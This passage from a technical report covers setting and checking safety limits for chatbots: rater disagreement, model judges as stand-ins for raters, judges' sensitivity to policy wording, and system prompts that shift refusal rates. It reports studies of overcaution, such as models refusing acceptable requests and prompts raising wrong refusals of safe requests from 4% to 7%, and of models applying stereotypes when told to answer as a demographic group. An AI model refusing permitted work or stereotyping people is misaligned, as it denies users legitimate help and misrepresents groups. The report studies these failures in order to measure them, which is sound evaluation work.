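Later researchers tried to train on disagreement instead of removing it. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave a model a learned numerical description of each rater and trained it to predict that person's label. This improved predictions on six of eight datasets. The gain varied by subject, with accuracy rising from 63% to 70% in one test on emotions but only from 75% to 77% in one on hate speech. The same people supplied the training and test labels, so the method can preserve the views of known raters but can't predict those of new raters. The copying method PAIR, which works on groups instead of individuals, kept calibration close to that of representative labels in its simulation of offensive language.

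Most chatbots learn from preferences, and *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* shows that the makeup of the rater pool matters there too. The researchers trained seven small and medium-sized models separately on women's and men's ratings. Women had rated the same replies as more toxic than men had, and the models trained on women's ratings produced replies that scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

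The same pattern appeared for emotional awareness. Black raters gave the original replies higher marks for it than White raters did, and conservatives gave higher marks than liberals. Yet models trained on the more generous groups' ratings scored almost five points lower on it. A lenient pool can produce a model that is worse on the quality it rated generously, probably because high marks give the training less to correct.

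The way the researchers combined ratings made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used:

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 points |
| Averaged the ratings of each reply | 22.9 |
| Took the majority rating | 15.8 |
| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Having more training examples can't be the main reason that keeping every rating worked better. It provides about three times as many examples as using one label per reply, but averaging, which also leaves one label per reply, did nearly as well. The weak result from using only unanimous replies is less surprising, because that method discards the 85% of replies on which raters disagreed.

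These figures measure how much less toxic the models became, not how closely they matched the raters' limit. A model can overshoot a population's limit by refusing things that most people accept. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so its own threshold affects every number, although its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time.

### Model judges as substitutes for raters

A developer can't ask a thousand people about every reply, so it will usually need a model judge. The four small models that Saakyan and colleagues tested as stand-ins for people missing from the rater pool did not reliably reproduce people's judgments. They beat a rule that always answers "unsafe" on DICES-990 and CREHate, but on D3 they failed to beat it for two quarters of the cultural map, secular countries that emphasize survival and traditional countries that emphasize self-expression. Existing safety datasets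 have few raters from those quarters, which might explain why the two models the researchers trained failed there. But Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, which only received instructions, failed as well.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports a broader test of 23 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers asked each model to rate texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on a five-point scale, then compared the probabilities it gave to the five answers with the spread of ratings from each demographic group. When the prompt didn't mention demographics, the models' answers were generally closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Models trained to follow instructions matched Black raters less closely than White raters, by an average equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings one step on the scale. Part of this gap came from having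 fewer Black raters per text, but the order of the groups stayed the same for these models after the researchers adjusted for that.

They then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. For offensiveness, asking instruction-following models to answer as a Black person moved their answers further from Black raters' ratings, by the equivalent of shifting 30% of the ratings one step. Asking them to answer as a woman also moved their answers further from women's ratings. The women in these data rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average rater did, but the instruction raised the models' ratings, apparently because of a stereotype that women are more easily offended. Larger models matched people better overall but didn't respond any better to these instructions.

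Agreement between several judges doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, models and people agreed 88% as well as people agreed with one another, but on two more subjective criteria the figures were 58% and 66%. Models can also agree with one another because they share a bias. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that models from Meta and Alibaba were consistently closer to some demographic groups of content-moderation raters than to others, although the pattern changed between models in one test.

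A developer can still use a model judge to apply a limit that people have set. The developer should describe the judge's ratings as estimates of those people's ratings and check them against new human ratings. Telling the judge to imagine a group missing from the rater pool adds no evidence about what that group thinks.

### When the policy's wording changes the verdict

Even a judge that matches a pool can stop matching it when someone edits the judge's instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of AI agents' actions and a written safety policy, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. In one test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, which should change verdicts. In another, they moved the policy's exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front, which should not affect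 verdicts. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if three people agreed that it preserved the policy's meaning.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also ran the same prompt three times. They subtracted the disagreement between those runs from the share of verdicts that changed after they moved the exceptions.

| Judge | Changed from strict to lenient policy | Changed after exceptions moved, beyond rerun noise | Rerun noise |
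|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Nearly all the verdicts that changed under the lenient policy went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges respond to a policy's meaning. For the three judges most affected by layout, changing the meaning had five to eight times the effect of changing the layout, which contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to both. Still, a layout effect of 6% to 9% is large enough to distort a reported failure rate. The sample contained far more ambiguous cases than usual, so all these figures would probably be lower on ordinary material.

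A changed verdict shows that the layout affected the judge, but the new verdict may be the better one. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and the judge rated the refusal unsafe on every run. After the exceptions were moved, it rated the refusal safe, which seems right.

GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no effect of layout beyond rerun noise. The researchers still rated it "fragile", with a score of 0.54 out of 1, because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent policies. That share doesn't show how often the model changed its verdicts. A judge that changed only two verdicts in a thousand, one of them on a clear case, would score even lower. Developers should report the separate rates instead of this combined score.

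The *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's request, can shift a limit in a similar way. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They calculated d′ and c in the same way as for human raters, counting a refusal as a flag.

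Whether the prompt emphasized refusing or answering accounted for 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the criterion, but only 8% in sensitivity. Every model refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing, and the average criterion fell from 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and wrong refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More specific instructions also increased refusals but did not reliably improve sensitivity.

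A developer who measures only refusals of unsafe requests would mistake the first change for better recognition of harm. The averages are more reliable than any one model's figures. Three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt because of the cost. A small model classified the responses and agreed with a human reader on 72 of 105. The analysis also counts a cautious partial answer as a failure to refuse, although that may be the best response to some requests.

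A limit is therefore a property of the whole system: the model, its system prompt, and any filter or judge with its policy. Changing any of these can move the limit even if the ratings and the cutoff stay the same.

### Checks and what counts as passing

To check the limit, a developer needs items that it didn't use in training and a new sample of raters from the target population. Some items should come at random from ordinary use, and others should be close to the limit. The developer should set its pass criteria before it sees the results. These are reasonable starting points:

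| Check | Example of a passing result |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Near the cutoff, predicted flag rates are within 5 points of actual ones for the population and for each group that the aggregation rule counts separately |
| Errors at the cutoff | The system misses under 5% of items that the rule would block and wrongly blocks under 1% of the rest, including among items about each targeted group |
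| Wording | An equivalent policy changes at most 2 points more verdicts than rerunning the same policy does |
| Repeated ratings | After some months, the flag rate on the same items has moved by less than 3 points |
| Other weights and rules | No decision about a severe harm depends on a single weighting choice that the developer can't justify |

To check calibration, the developer sorts items into bands by their predicted flag rate and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of people who flagged those items. A single prediction can't be right for groups that flag an item at different rates. In the earlier example, a prediction of 39.75% would be exactly right for the population but 30 points too low for group Z. If the rule blocks whatever most members of any group would flag, the model has to predict each group's rate separately, and each group's predictions have to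 pass the calibration check.

A well-calibrated system can still make bad decisions, because scores that are too high for some items and too low for others can average out within a band. The developer should therefore apply the aggregation rule to people's ratings and count how often the system's decision differs from the result. Items whose confidence interval includes the limit have no settled answer, so the developer should count them separately.

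The test set also needs enough items about small groups. To be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 5% of the items about group Z that it should block, the developer needs 59 such items with no misses, or 153 with three misses. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of acceptable items, the developer needs 299 acceptable items with no errors. The second standard is stricter because wrong blocks can far outnumber correct ones when most replies are harmless.

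The wording check is stricter than the one used by Weng and colleagues, who treated an effect as important only if it exceeded 5 points. Under their threshold, a judge could change one verdict in twenty because of layout and still pass. The developer should run the test with the real product's policy and system prompt, and repeat it after editing either.

Google's two-phase study shows one way to repeat the ratings. Aroyo and colleagues had 96 people rate the 990 conversations in each phase, four months apart, and 19 people took part in both. The number of times those 19 contradicted themselves is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers each repeated. Each conversation came with 25 questions, so ten contradictions could be a tiny fraction of a person's answers. But the person with 3,199 contradictions must have changed at least about 13% of their answers, even if they rated every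 conversation both times.

A developer should report the share of answers that changed and compare it with what chance would produce. Someone who flagged 10% of items at random would still give the same answer to 82% of them the second time. Individual inconsistency doesn't necessarily move the limit, because the flag rate stays the same if as many people switch from "safe" to "unsafe" as from "unsafe" to "safe".

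Mixing returning raters with new ones helps explain any change. If only the returning raters have become more lenient, the work may have hardened them, and the developer can keep the original limit. If new raters from the same population are more lenient too, that population's tolerance may have shifted, and the developer should reconsider the limit.

The last check needs no new ratings. The developer recalculates every decision without weights, with other reasonable weights, with slightly different cutoffs, and under other aggregation rules, then lists the decisions that change. The 39.75% item would be on that list, since two of the four rules block it and two allow it. If a decision changes with the weights, that suggests the developer should recruit more raters from the groups involved. Recruiting more raters can't resolve a decision that changes with the rule, so the developer should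 explain why it chose its rule.

### What to publish

The developer should publish the results with enough detail for someone else to repeat the checks:

- The exact question that raters answered, including whether it asked about harm to themselves or to others, a distinction that Wang and colleagues found most safety evaluations leave unclear.
- The share of each group that flagged each test item, with the number of raters. Where an item is too dangerous to release, a description of its subject can replace the text.
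- The method used to turn ratings into training data, and whether the model learned from majority labels or from the full spread.
- The versions of the model and any judge, the policy text, the system prompt, the cutoff, and how often identical reruns gave different verdicts.
- The result of every check against the criterion set in advance, including failures, with separate error rates for items about each targeted group.
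- The decisions that change under other weights or rules, and the date of the next round of ratings.
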